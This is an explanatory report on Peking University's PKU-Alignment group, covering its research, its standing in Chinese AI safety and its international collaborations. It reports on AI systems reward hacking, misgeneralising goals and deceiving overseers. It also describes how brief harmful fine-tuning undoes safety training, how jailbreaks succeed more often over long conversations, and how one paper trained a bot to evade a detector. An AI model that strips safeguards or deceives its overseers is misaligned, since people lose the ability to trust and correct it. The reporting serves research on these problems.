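# PKU-Alignment's place in Chinese AI safety research and international exchange

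## The Peking University group and its research

PKU-Alignment is a research group at Peking University in Beijing that studies AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system's behaviour match what people intend and value. Yaodong Yang, an assistant professor at the university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, leads it. The group writes papers on the safety of language models and releases much of the data and software behind them for free. People who call it important may mean its rank among Chinese AI safety institutions, its contacts with researchers abroad, or how many other teams use its data and code. The group could be important in one of these ways and not the others, so each claim needs its own evidence.

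### Names and affiliations

Yang's work appears under several names, of which PKU-Alignment is the narrowest. On the code-sharing site GitHub, PKU-Alignment describes itself as a research team that works on alignment techniques for large language models. The team also shares datasets and models on a page under the same name, which includes its *Towards Safety Alignment of Text2Video Generation*. On its website, the PKU-Alignment Group says it is "under the PKU Pair-Lab".

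The PKU Alignment and Interaction Research Lab (PAIR Lab) is Yang's wider laboratory. PAIR Lab's *Our Mission* lists reinforcement learning and game theory alongside alignment. SCAI's *Yaodong YANG* (2023), a profile from a Singapore conference on AI, identified Yang as the lab's leader in December 2023, and the group's website still placed PKU-Alignment under the lab when it announced papers for the late-2025 NeurIPS conference.

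The Center for AI Safety and Governance (CAISG) is a university centre that brings together computer science, law and ethics. Ping Zhang is its director and Yang its executive director. Peking University's *AI+Humanities and Social Sciences Centers* listed them in those posts in mid-2025, as did a later version, *Centers for AI+Humanities and Social Sciences*, in mid-2026.

Yang's post at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory, is harder to date. The Berggruen Institute's *Yaodong Yang*, a profile from his 2024–2025 fellowship, lists him as BAAI's Chief Scientist for LLM (large language model) Safety, but it is unclear whether he still holds the post. BAAI and Peking University were among the institutions that released FlagSafe, a model safety platform, in May 2026, according to Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026). The joint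 release is evidence of a tie between the two institutions, but only weak evidence that Yang still holds his post.

Peking University also has an LLM Safety Alignment Center at its innovation centre in the Lin-gang area of Shanghai. The web page *LLM Safety Alignment Center* names Yang as chief scientist. The page is promotional and says a lot about what language models can do for small businesses. It is undated but probably from around 2024, since it mentions a method that the group released in February of that year and credits Yang with over four thousand citations, compared with more than five thousand in the Berggruen profile. The achievements it lists are those of the Beijing team, so the centre looks more like another outlet for the same research than a separate group. The centre's present status is unknown.

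Yaodong Yang earned a doctorate at University College London and worked at the insurer AIG, Huawei's British arm and King's College London before joining Peking University. His faculty page there, still online in 2026, listed him as an assistant professor. Jiaming Ji, the lead author of several of the group's best-known papers, is one of Yang's doctoral students and a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

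### Alignment, RLHF and preference datasets

Developers build a language model in two broad steps. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of text. It can then continue almost any passage, including an abusive or dangerous one. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on much smaller sets of examples so that it answers questions and declines some requests. Most practical alignment work happens during fine-tuning.

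The simplest version, supervised fine-tuning, has the model imitate sample answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people instead compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which answers people will prefer, and developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The collected choices form a preference dataset. Such datasets are widely shared because other teams can reuse them without paying for the human labour again. The more helpful of two answers may also be the more harmful one. For the dataset described in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) had people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

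### From safe reinforcement learning to deception

The team started in safe reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards while keeping some measure of harm under a limit. It applied the idea to language models in 2023 and 2024 with the BeaverTails dataset and the Safe RLHF method. From late 2024 it extended alignment training to multimodal models, which handle images, sound or video as well as text. In late 2025 members of the group released a long survey of AI deception, in which systems mislead the people who use or oversee them.

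The group's newest papers mostly continue its multimodal work or turn to agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. The group had four papers at NeurIPS 2025. *SafeMT* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), presented at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), tested 17 multimodal models on 10,000 harmful conversations and found that attacks succeeded more often as the conversations got longer. *When Slower Isn't Truer* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reported that models that reason at length are more prone than faster ones to invent details when an image is incomplete or misleading. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) is a filter that predicts which tools would give an agent dangerous reach and withholds them.

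Yang's publication list is broader than this, so counting every entry as alignment research would give too high a total. The list includes, for example, work on household assistants and *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a social media bot to write so much like a person that it got past a bot detector increasingly often.

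### "Language Models Resist Alignment"

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the group's most decorated paper, is about why fine-tuning undoes safety training so easily. Ji and colleagues first released it in June 2024, presented an early version at a NeurIPS workshop that year, and published the final version at ACL's July 2025 meeting in Vienna. ACL's record of the paper lists a Best Paper award, which three other papers also won. Rada Mihalcea and Roi Reichart led the committee, according to the proceedings' front matter (ACL, 2025).

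The argument rests on a known equivalence between prediction and compression. If a model gives the next token (a word or part of one) a probability p, a suitable code can store that token in −log₂ p bits. Text that the model predicts well therefore takes few bits, and the total code length is the quantity that training is designed to minimize. Ji and colleagues treat the model as a compression program with one code for everything it has trained on. They represent each dataset as a tree of possible token sequences, assume that a bigger model captures the tree to a greater depth, and merge the trees by averaging their branches in proportion to dataset size. A pre-training corpus is much larger than an alignment dataset, so it largely determines the shared code.

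Now suppose someone adds a little new data. Call the pre-training data D₁, the alignment data D₂ and the new data D₃. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by that of D₂, a very large number, and l the size of D₃ divided by that of D₂, a very small one. The central theorem is

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

where γ₁ and γ₂ are normalised measures of how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂, and Θ means "up to a constant factor". As the new data grows, the fit to the alignment data changes roughly k times as fast as the fit to the pre-training data. With a corpus 10,000 times the size of the alignment set, that is a factor of 10,000, give or take the constant. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end: the same force stretches the soft one much further than the stiff one.

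There are reasons to be cautious about the theorem. It assumes that all the datasets follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution, which the paper gives as its main theoretical limitation. It also pools the three datasets, whereas in practice fine-tuning comes last. The signs are puzzling too, because the paper defines the normalised measure as a constant minus the compression rate, so a higher value should mean a better fit, but it then treats a higher value as a worse fit. This doesn't affect the ratio between the two rates, but it does affect the claim that both fits get worse, for which the experiments are better evidence.

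"Elasticity" is the paper's name for the overall effect. A model is elastic if a simple procedure, using far less data than its alignment took, can bring it close to its state before alignment. Elasticity has two parts, resistance and rebound. Resistance means that a pre-trained model tends to keep its original distribution of outputs. Rebound means that the more alignment training a model has had, the faster it reverts when fine-tuned in the opposite direction. "Resist" is a metaphor from mechanics, and none of this implies that the model has a motive.

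To test resistance, the team fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B (the numbers are billions of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model) on three datasets: Alpaca, TruthfulQA and BeaverTails. They saved three successive snapshots of each model, collected the snapshots' answers to fresh prompts, and trained the snapshots on one another's answers. Training a later snapshot on an earlier one's answers (backward) produced a lower training loss than the reverse (forward) in all 27 comparisons. Some gaps are wide, such as 0.2268 backward against 0.3229 forward for Llama3-8B on Alpaca. Others are tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721 for Llama2-7B on TruthfulQA, and the table has no error bars. The lower loss may reflect resistance, but it could also mean that the earlier snapshots' answers were easier to predict.

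The rebound test is closer to what an attacker would do. The team trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 "positive" examples, either favourable film reviews from IMDb or safe answers from BeaverTails. They then fine-tuned each model on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models with more positive training began with better scores, fell faster and ended up worse. In each case, scores dropped steeply at first and then levelled off, which the team takes as a sign that the model had nearly returned to its pre-trained behaviour.

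The effect appeared to grow with scale. Among Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones dropped more steeply at first and more slowly afterwards. Snapshots of TinyLlama, a small open model, showed the same pattern as its pre-training data rose from 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens and from 2 to 3 trillion. On the film-review task, the pattern with size and data also held when the team did the reversal with direct preference optimisation, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The pattern with size held when they trained on negative reviews first and positive ones second, which suggests a pull towards whatever pre-training produced and not towards bad behaviour as such.

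It is unclear how much of this carries over to frontier models. The largest model in the paper, Qwen1.5 72B, showed the effect on film reviews, but the evidence for a trend with size comes from three small models in one family. The paper leaves a quantitative analysis of whether elasticity intensifies as models grow to future work. The alignment training was also light, with at most 10,000 examples in the rebound tests, and commercial developers do far more. By the paper's logic, a larger share of alignment data should weaken the pull, but these experiments don't show by how much. The attack requires fine-tuning the model, so it bears most directly on models whose weights anyone can download.

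The closest thing to a replication is *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, May 2026). The three researchers work at Tsinghua University, the University of Tokyo and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, outside Yang's group, although Dong and Yang are both credited on a 2025 leaderboard paper with dozens of authors. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B safety training, then fine-tuned them on unsafe BeaverTails answers, with three random seeds. Safety quickly fell back to its starting level however long the safety training had lasted. This confirms the rebound but is slightly at odds with the claim that deeper alignment reverses faster. Models that the researchers had deliberately misaligned also rebounded, within a few steps of harmless training.

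Huang and colleagues also took models whose scores had returned to the starting level and repeated the original training. Models that had previously received more of that training relearned it faster, which elasticity does not explain. Two models that behave alike can therefore still differ in what they have retained. Safety training on narrow, template-like answers was also undone sooner than training on more diverse data. The researchers' theory covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and they say it is unclear whether it holds at industrial scale.

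Other researchers have extended or challenged the elasticity account. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends it to single training examples, some of which trigger much more reversion than others. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a rival explanation that does not depend on dataset sizes. In this explanation, fine-tuning on an unrelated task at first changes the model in directions that do not affect safety, but training dynamics make that separation unstable. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which cites the Peking University paper, reports that filtering pre-training data makes safeguards harder to remove. That fits the elasticity account well, since Ji and colleagues had suggested cleaning pre-training data, while warning about the cost.

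The size trend still needs a proper test, because the models that Huang and colleagues used had 2 and 8 billion parameters and came from different families. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews research on poisoned data and harmful fine-tuning. It lists one result in which larger models, between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, were more susceptible, and several that showed fragility with no reported trend. Testing a wider range of sizes is feasible. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) covers models from 8 to 671 billion parameters in a study of emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly more broadly. This effect differs from rebound, but it was also worse in larger models (a correlation of 0.67), and it appeared consistently only above 200 billion parameters, well above the size of any model in the Peking University experiments.

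## The group's standing among Chinese AI safety institutions

PKU-Alignment's standing among Chinese AI safety institutions rests mainly on its many papers and other researchers' high regard for its work. Its government role appears small, and its influence on how Chinese companies handle safety is hard to determine.

Much of the evidence on papers comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance and publishes a series of reports called *State of AI Safety in China*. The first report came out in October 2023, when the organisation was called Concordia Consulting. It was about 160 pages long, according to *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), a forum post that reproduced its summary. Concordia briefed more than a dozen organisations on the report, including Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution, so its list of "key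 research groups" affects which Chinese teams foreigners hear about.

### How Concordia AI picks key research groups

The second edition, *The State of AI Safety in China*, came out in May 2024 and describes the method. Concordia's staff first collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. They kept only work on frontier AI, which they defined as highly capable general models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and specialised systems in dangerous fields, such as bioengineering.

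They then noted each paper's last two or three authors. Senior researchers in computer science are usually listed last, so Concordia assumes these people guided the work and calls them "anchor" authors. Concordia listed a group if at least one of its researchers was an anchor author on three or more of the papers.

Eleven groups qualified for the 2024 list, down from 13 in October 2023. Concordia dropped five groups for lack of relevant papers, merged two Tsinghua University groups whose safety work had the same leader, and added four new ones. The Peking University group is on the 2024 list but is not one of the four additions, so it must also have been on the 2023 list and kept its place under the stricter criteria.

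Three papers is still a low threshold. The report gives an average of nearly 15 papers a month for the last six months of the period and 6 a month for the seven months before that, or about 130 in all, so a group could qualify with just over 2% of them. The list identifies groups with a steady programme of frontier safety research but does not rank them.

Concordia labels the group "PKU CAISG / PAIR", combining the university's governance centre and Yang's laboratory. In its survey of notable papers, Concordia credits Yang with work on sociotechnical alignment and weak-to-strong correction. Sociotechnical alignment concerns whether an AI system suits the society and institutions around it as well as its user. In weak-to-strong correction, a small model learns to rewrite a larger model's answers. This matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves,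 and the 2024 report lists the method among preliminary attempts to solve that problem.

Concordia measured peer recognition by checking whether any anchor author in a group had won or been nominated for a best paper award at one of nine machine learning conferences, or appeared on a Stanford list of the most cited 2% of scientists in their field. Eight of the 11 groups, including the Peking University group, had at least one of these honours. Concordia calls the two measures incomplete and lagging. The citation data stopped at the end of 2022, before the group had done most of its work on language models, and an award for an old paper on another subject would count as much as one for safety research. The group's 2025 ACL award is better evidence because it went to a paper on alignment.

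Concordia acknowledges that restricting its count to frontier models excludes many safety papers on smaller models, and it gives this as one reason why interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, makes up such a small share of the count. For the Peking University group, the loss is probably greatest in safe reinforcement learning, where the team started and where much of the work doesn't involve large language models. Datasets and software also add nothing to the count beyond the papers that describe them, which is a drawback for a group that releases many of both.

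The anchor rule favours laboratories where one professor signs most of the papers. A department where five people each guided two papers would not make the list, despite having ten papers in total. The rule also treats a senior author who contributed little beyond their name the same as one who designed the study.

### The later editions

The group is harder to follow after 2024. Concordia AI announced the 2026 edition in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, on 14 July 2026. According to *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), a Cognitive Revolution podcast about a research trip to the country, that edition covers July 2025 to June 2026 and has a companion website for exploring the paper database.

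Secondary sources report the main figures from the 2026 edition. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reported that Concordia counted 57 frontier safety papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. A single month may be unrepresentative, but The Cognitive Revolution gives a similar range of 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026, based on the same database. The edition lists 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one paper in ten.

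Neither account mentions the Peking University group, and its entry in the 2025 and 2026 editions could not be found, so it is unclear whether it kept its place. It probably did, because it has continued to publish on large multimodal models and agents, which fall within Concordia's scope. But a place on the list means less than it did, because the list has more than doubled in length. The monthly number of papers has also grown roughly fourfold since early 2024, so a group could publish as much as before and still account for a much smaller share of the field.

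### Concordia AI's ties to the groups it lists

Concordia has some ties to the groups it assesses. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, and another staff member, Kwan Yee Ng, are co-authors of the alignment survey that Yang's group released in October 2023. They are also two of the four people who wrote Concordia's 2026 edition. The survey came out during the period covered by the 2024 edition, so Concordia may have counted a paper that its own staff helped write.

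This probably did not affect the 2024 list. The survey could count as at most one of the three papers the group needed. Besides the work that Concordia singled out, Yang's team also released the BeaverTails dataset and the Safe RLHF method during the period, each with its own paper. Concordia adapted its categories from the American researcher Dan Hendrycks, not from the survey. The Peking University team has its own scheme, RICE (robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality).

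A subtler bias could affect which papers Concordia counts as frontier safety research, since people who have written a survey together are likely to see the field in similar ways. Concordia publishes its database, so anyone who doubts its choices can recount the papers.

Concordia seems to have closer ties to Shanghai AI Lab than to Yang's group. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes a framework for managing frontier AI risks that Concordia and the lab jointly published at the time of the 2025 World AI Conference. If partnership with Concordia helps a group's standing in Concordia's reports, Shanghai AI Lab has more to gain than Yang's group.

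### Shanghai AI Lab and the university groups

The papers that the 2024 edition picked out give a rough idea of how research agendas differed at the time.

| Group | Type of institution | Work that the 2024 edition picked out |
|---|---|---|
| PKU CAISG / PAIR | University | Sociotechnical alignment; weak-to-strong correction |
| Shanghai AI Lab | State-backed laboratory | SALAD-Bench, a test of dangerous uses; attacks that disguise requests as code; Flames, a test of values |
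| Fudan NLP | University | Making models forget harmful material; aligning agents with social norms; watermarks; safe use of tools |
| Tsinghua TSAIL | University | Image attacks on Bard and GPT-4V; attacks on systems of several agents |
| ByteDance Responsible AI | Company | Making models forget harmful material; watermarks |
| Microsoft Research Asia | Company | A library of safety guidelines for models; misuse of AI in chemistry |

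Yang's group stands out for concentrating on alignment in the narrow sense of changing what a model is inclined to do. TSAIL (Tsinghua's Statistical AI and Learning Group) mostly attacked models to find their weak points, and Shanghai AI Lab mostly built tests. Fudan University's natural language processing group worked on the widest range of topics. The table shows Concordia's choice of examples, not the groups' full output. For instance, it has no row for Huang Minlie's Conversational AI group (CoAI) at Tsinghua, which Concordia counted as one group with the university's Foundation Model Research Center. That combined group was on the list of 11 and had at least one of the research honours.

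Shanghai AI Lab publishes far more than Yang's group. If its one-in-ten share of frontier safety papers held in April 2026, it contributed to five or six that month. Yang's group had four papers at NeurIPS 2025, although a single conference is only part of a year's work. The comparison also slightly favors the lab, since a large laboratory with many partners will co-author papers that others led. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* notes, for example, that Fudan's group developed Flames with the lab.

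Safety is a secondary concern for Shanghai AI Lab. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 review of Chinese bodies that do similar work to other countries' AI safety institutes, describes the lab as a government-backed institution that exists mainly to support the Chinese AI industry and produce technical breakthroughs. But it also runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating models. Among Chinese groups that study alignment as a subject in its own right, Yang's group has a stronger position than its share of papers suggests.

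Tsinghua may become a closer rival. In July 2026 its College of AI launched an AI safety hub modelled on Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI. The hub plans to send students abroad and bring in residents from other countries. The Cognitive Revolution's host attended the launch and found no English-language coverage of it. In their slides, the speakers cited work by Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute. The hub is too new to judge by its results, but it is competing with Peking University for the same students and foreign visitors.

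All these university groups benefit from China having few independent non-profit organisations working on AI safety, because work that an American non-profit might do tends to happen in universities instead. In an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, quoted by EconoTimes, Nick Corvino describes independent safety researchers in China as having "basically no money". A professor with students and a university post is therefore in a fairly strong position. It is unclear how much money and computing power Yang's group has, so a comparison of resources can't go much beyond the type of institution.

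### Official roles and the China AI Safety and Development Association

Shanghai AI Lab also has the clearest official role. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) reports that the lab's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a working group on AI safety, apparently under TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. The working group's four vice-chairs come from the national computer emergency response centre, the state think tank CAICT, a Ministry of Public Security research institute and the national centre for testing information security, and none is from Peking University. TC260's priorities for 2026 include agent safety and safety guardrails, both close to what Yang's group studies, so Yang's group may well have something to contribute even without a leading position.

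City governments have also created institutes. Shanghai set up an AI safety and governance laboratory in July 2024, and Beijing set up the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance that September, according to the review of the year in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, leads the Beijing institute. The city's backing gives it a public mandate that a professor's laboratory lacks. Yang's post as executive director of CAISG is a university appointment. His BAAI post, if he still holds it, is at a state-backed laboratory, which brings him closer to government but does not make him a regulator.

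Peking University has a part in the body that represents China on AI safety abroad. When the AI safety institutes of nine countries and the European Union first met as a network in November 2024, China was absent, as MERICS's *Profile* of Shanghai AI Lab recounts. Observers wondered whether Beijing would name a single institution as its counterpart or link several together. It linked several in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted around the Paris AI summit of February 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted the association as a bid to take part in international discussions of AI safety.

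Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the association China's "self-described counterpart" to the foreign institutes. Its Chinese name translates more literally as a "research network" for AI development and safety, which describes it better because its members are existing institutions that keep their own staff and research programmes. The association does have some convening power, having hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference reports.

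Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) names Peking University, not PKU-Alignment or CAISG, among the founding members. Yang is a plausible representative because of his position at CAISG, but others at the university could also fill the role. Concordia's 2024 list included a second Peking University group, the Computer Vision and Digital Art Lab, which had found signs that language models track other people's beliefs. The membership shows that the government takes Peking University seriously on AI safety, but it doesn't show much about Yang's group in particular.

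### Company safety teams

Chinese developers disclose little about safety, so an outside group's influence on them would be hard to see even if it were large. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis. It covered 857 models that nine leading companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

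Counting by model can understate how much safety testing companies do, because a company that tests its flagship and then releases ten small variants scores badly, and companies may also test in private. Counting by company gives a better result, with five out of ten publishing safety evaluations, according to The Cognitive Revolution. However, the Chinese companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish frontier safety frameworks had not done so by mid-2026.

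Regulators seem to have far more influence over these companies than academics do. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese frontier laboratories as generally treating safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority. According to The Cognitive Revolution, companies are in touch with the Cyberspace Administration of China every week and sometimes every day. Peking University's claim that the team's research leads the industry is promotion and is not evidence of what companies do. A developer training or testing its models with the group's data and methods would be better evidence.

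ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may be starting to change the pattern. In October 2026 its AI research unit, Seed, announced a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) reports that the newspaper The Paper called it the first of its kind at a Chinese frontier laboratory. Yan Lin leads the department and reports to the head of Seed, Wu Yonghui. The department will write specifications for how models should behave, run safety evaluations and alignment training, and work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

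TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) reports that members of the Responsible AI team and some Chat team staff will move into the department. The Responsible AI team was one of Concordia's key groups in 2024, although the researchers behind its safety papers worked in the United States. The new department is separate from the company-wide AI data and safety department that ByteDance reportedly formed two months earlier. TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) places that company-wide department on the same level as Seed.

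Seed's resources are the important part for Yang's group. Seed is hiring 10 researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, and it has promised the team computing capacity comparable to that of its frontier model teams, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Few university laboratories could match that. A company team can also study alignment while training a commercial model, whereas the experiments behind the Peking University group's best-known paper relied on small open models. If Seed keeps its promise, it could overtake the university groups in large-scale alignment research, though it may publish less of what it learns.

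Seed has also said that it will work with universities and seek independent testing. It has not named any partners, but PKU-Alignment is an obvious candidate because it specialises in alignment and is in the same city.

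## Collaboration and exchange with researchers abroad

PKU-Alignment's ties abroad consist mostly of joint papers and Yang's own contacts. Yang studied and worked in London, and in 2024 signed the statements of two international safety dialogues. There is no sign of a formal partnership in which the group and a Western university or laboratory commit people or money to shared work.

Papers written with colleagues in Hong Kong should be counted separately. Universities there teach in English and recruit worldwide, but the city is part of China, so these papers are not evidence of cooperation between China and the West.

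### The alignment survey

The group's best-known work with foreign colleagues is *AI Alignment*, a long survey of the field first released in October 2023 (Ji, Qiu et al., 2023). The February 2024 version has 24 authors, 16 of them at Peking University. Four were at Western universities: Yawen Duan and Zhonghao He at Cambridge, Stephen McAleer at Carnegie Mellon and Aidan O'Gara at the University of Southern California. Jie Fu and Yike Guo were at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), and Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng were at Concordia AI. The project was probably run from Beijing, since the four authors credited with equal contributions and the corresponding author, Yang, were all at Peking University. It is unclear who wrote which part.

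The survey's RICE scheme sets four objectives for an aligned system. Robustness means the system keeps behaving as intended in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. Interpretability means people can understand how it reaches its outputs. Controllability means people can direct and stop it. Ethicality means it respects human values and moral norms.

Ji and colleagues then divide the field's work into two parts. Forward alignment means training a system to be aligned, and covers learning from feedback, including RLHF, and learning under distribution shift, when conditions differ from those in training. Backward alignment means checking whether the training worked and governing the system accordingly. It covers assurance, such as safety tests and interpretability research, and the rules that governments, companies and outside auditors apply. The two parts form a cycle because what testers find should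 shape the next round of training. Neither part corresponds neatly to particular RICE objectives, since one technique often serves several.

Two kinds of failure help explain why the survey includes both kinds of training. In reward hacking, a system exploits the gap between what its designers measure and what they want. In goal misgeneralisation, it learns the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. The survey's example is the video game CoinRun, where a trained agent often ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin after researchers moved it. Better feedback helps with reward hacking but may not prevent goal misgeneralisation.

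Much of this vocabulary comes from Western research, and the survey's main contribution is how it organises the material. It also treats extinction risk as a serious concern, citing polls of researchers and the 2023 statement that compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The Beijing team and its Western co-authors were therefore working from largely the same literature.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists the survey among 13 research frameworks that it drew on alongside the International AI Safety Report, but it groups research into risk assessment, development and control rather than using RICE. Tse, Ng and Juntao Dai, who co-wrote the survey, also took part in the Singapore process, so the citation is not fully independent.

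*Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) builds on RICE more directly. It proposes going beyond interpretability to explainability, where a system with an internal model of cause and effect could explain why it expects an action to threaten a particular value. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) uses the survey's classification but contrasts it with a scheme that treats robustness and monitoring as safety problems separate from alignment. The two differ on what alignment covers, because RICE includes robustness in it.

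In March 2024, the team announced that the US standards agency NIST had recognised the survey, though this recognition could mean anything from a citation to an endorsement. The journal *ACM Computing Surveys* accepted the survey in September 2025.

### Later joint papers

The group's later work with Western researchers is more limited. *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) ranked 26 language models from 14 organisations on safety and capability together. It measured each model's distance from a perfect score on both, because averaging the two scores would let high capability make up for poor safety. For example, a model that scores 90 for capability and 30 for safety has the same average as one that scores 60 on each, but its straight-line distance from a perfect score is about 71 points, compared with about 57 for the other.

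*Libra-Leaderboard* has 35 authors, including Iryna Gurevych of the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany. Donghai Hong, who worked on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, is 13th on the list, and Yang is 25th. Duan, from the alignment survey, is also a co-author. It's hard to tell who did what from such a long list, but nothing suggests that Yang's group led the project.

Yang also helped write *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Yao, Abramova et al.), a policy report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The writing group included Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton, Vincent Müller of the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg and Danil Kerimi of the Technical University of Munich, as well as staff from Tencent and Nokia Shanghai Bell. The report lists the writers by institution but does not specify who wrote what. Membership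 of such a broad group is weaker evidence of collaboration than a joint experiment would be.

Work with Hong Kong is more regular. The ACL's archive lists seven papers by Yang for 2026, and Guo and his HKUST colleague Sirui Han co-authored two of them, *SafeMT* and *When Slower Isn't Truer*. They also co-authored at least three papers from 2025. One of these, *SafeLawBench* (Cao, Zhu et al., 2025), tests models' safety against legal standards with 24,860 multiple-choice questions. None of the 20 models it tested got more than 80.5% right, and the average was 68.8%. The archive doesn't list affiliations, so it doesn't show how many of Yang's other co-authors work in the West.

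### Students and staff

Yang's career is the clearest example of a researcher moving between countries. Yang took a master's degree at Imperial College London, according to SCAI, then did a doctorate and worked in London before moving to Beijing. Ji's visiting post at HKUST is another tie to Hong Kong.

Yang was also a 2024–2025 China Fellow of the Los Angeles-based Berggruen Institute. The institute does not mention a stay abroad in its profile of Yang, so the fellowship is better evidence of recognition by a foreign institution than of time spent abroad.

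It is unclear how many of the group's students have gone on to Western universities or laboratories. Duan and He were at Cambridge when they worked on the survey, but they may not have moved there from Yang's group. Dai stayed in China, moving from Peking University to BAAI between the survey's 2024 version and the Singapore meeting of April 2025. Fu also seems to have stayed, leaving HKUST for Shanghai AI Lab by July 2025, if the Jie Fu listed there is the same person.

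### Dialogues and conferences

Yang took part in the Singapore Conference on AI in December 2023. The February 2024 version of the group's survey cites the conference's 12 questions for the global AI community to introduce a discussion of AI's effects on society. The team must have added this passage after the conference, because the first version came out in October 2023.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists, mainly from China and the West. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first in October 2023. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Yang as a signatory of the 2024 Beijing and Venice statements. The Beijing signatories called for red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power or deceive their creators. The Venice signatories called AI safety a "global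 public good" and asked for emergency agreements between states and more money for safety research.

| Meeting | Date | Yang's part |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, near Oxford | October 2023 | Not a signatory |
| Singapore Conference on AI | December 2023 | Participant |
| IDAIS, Beijing | March 2024 | Signatory |
| IDAIS, Venice | September 2024 | Signatory |
| Singapore Consensus | April 2025 | Not listed |
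| IDAIS, Shanghai | July 2025 | Not a signatory |
| Singapore Consensus | May 2026 | Not listed |
| IDAIS, London | 2026 | Unclear |
| World AI Conference, Shanghai | July 2026 | Unclear |

PKU-Alignment's most surprising absence is from the Shanghai dialogue. The signatories listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* include nobody from Peking University or BAAI. Yet the dialogue was about AI deception, and members of the group say that Bengio and Russell praised the group's deception survey later that year, so Yang's team evidently still had some contact with the dialogue's leading figures. Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute were partners in the event, which may partly explain the absence.

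Peking University is missing from both Singapore lists too. Tsinghua University has eight people on the 2025 list, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists five contributors from Shanghai AI Lab. Tse and Ng appear on both lists. The pattern suggests that other institutions now represent Chinese safety research at these meetings more often than Yang's group does, although an absence can have a mundane cause, such as a clash of dates.

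It is harder to tell whether Yang took part in two of the 2026 meetings. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names only the four founders among the participants. The London meeting concentrated on cyberattacks and biological misuse, which are further from Yang's field than deception. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) names the heads of state and government who attended, but this doesn't show whether Yang did.

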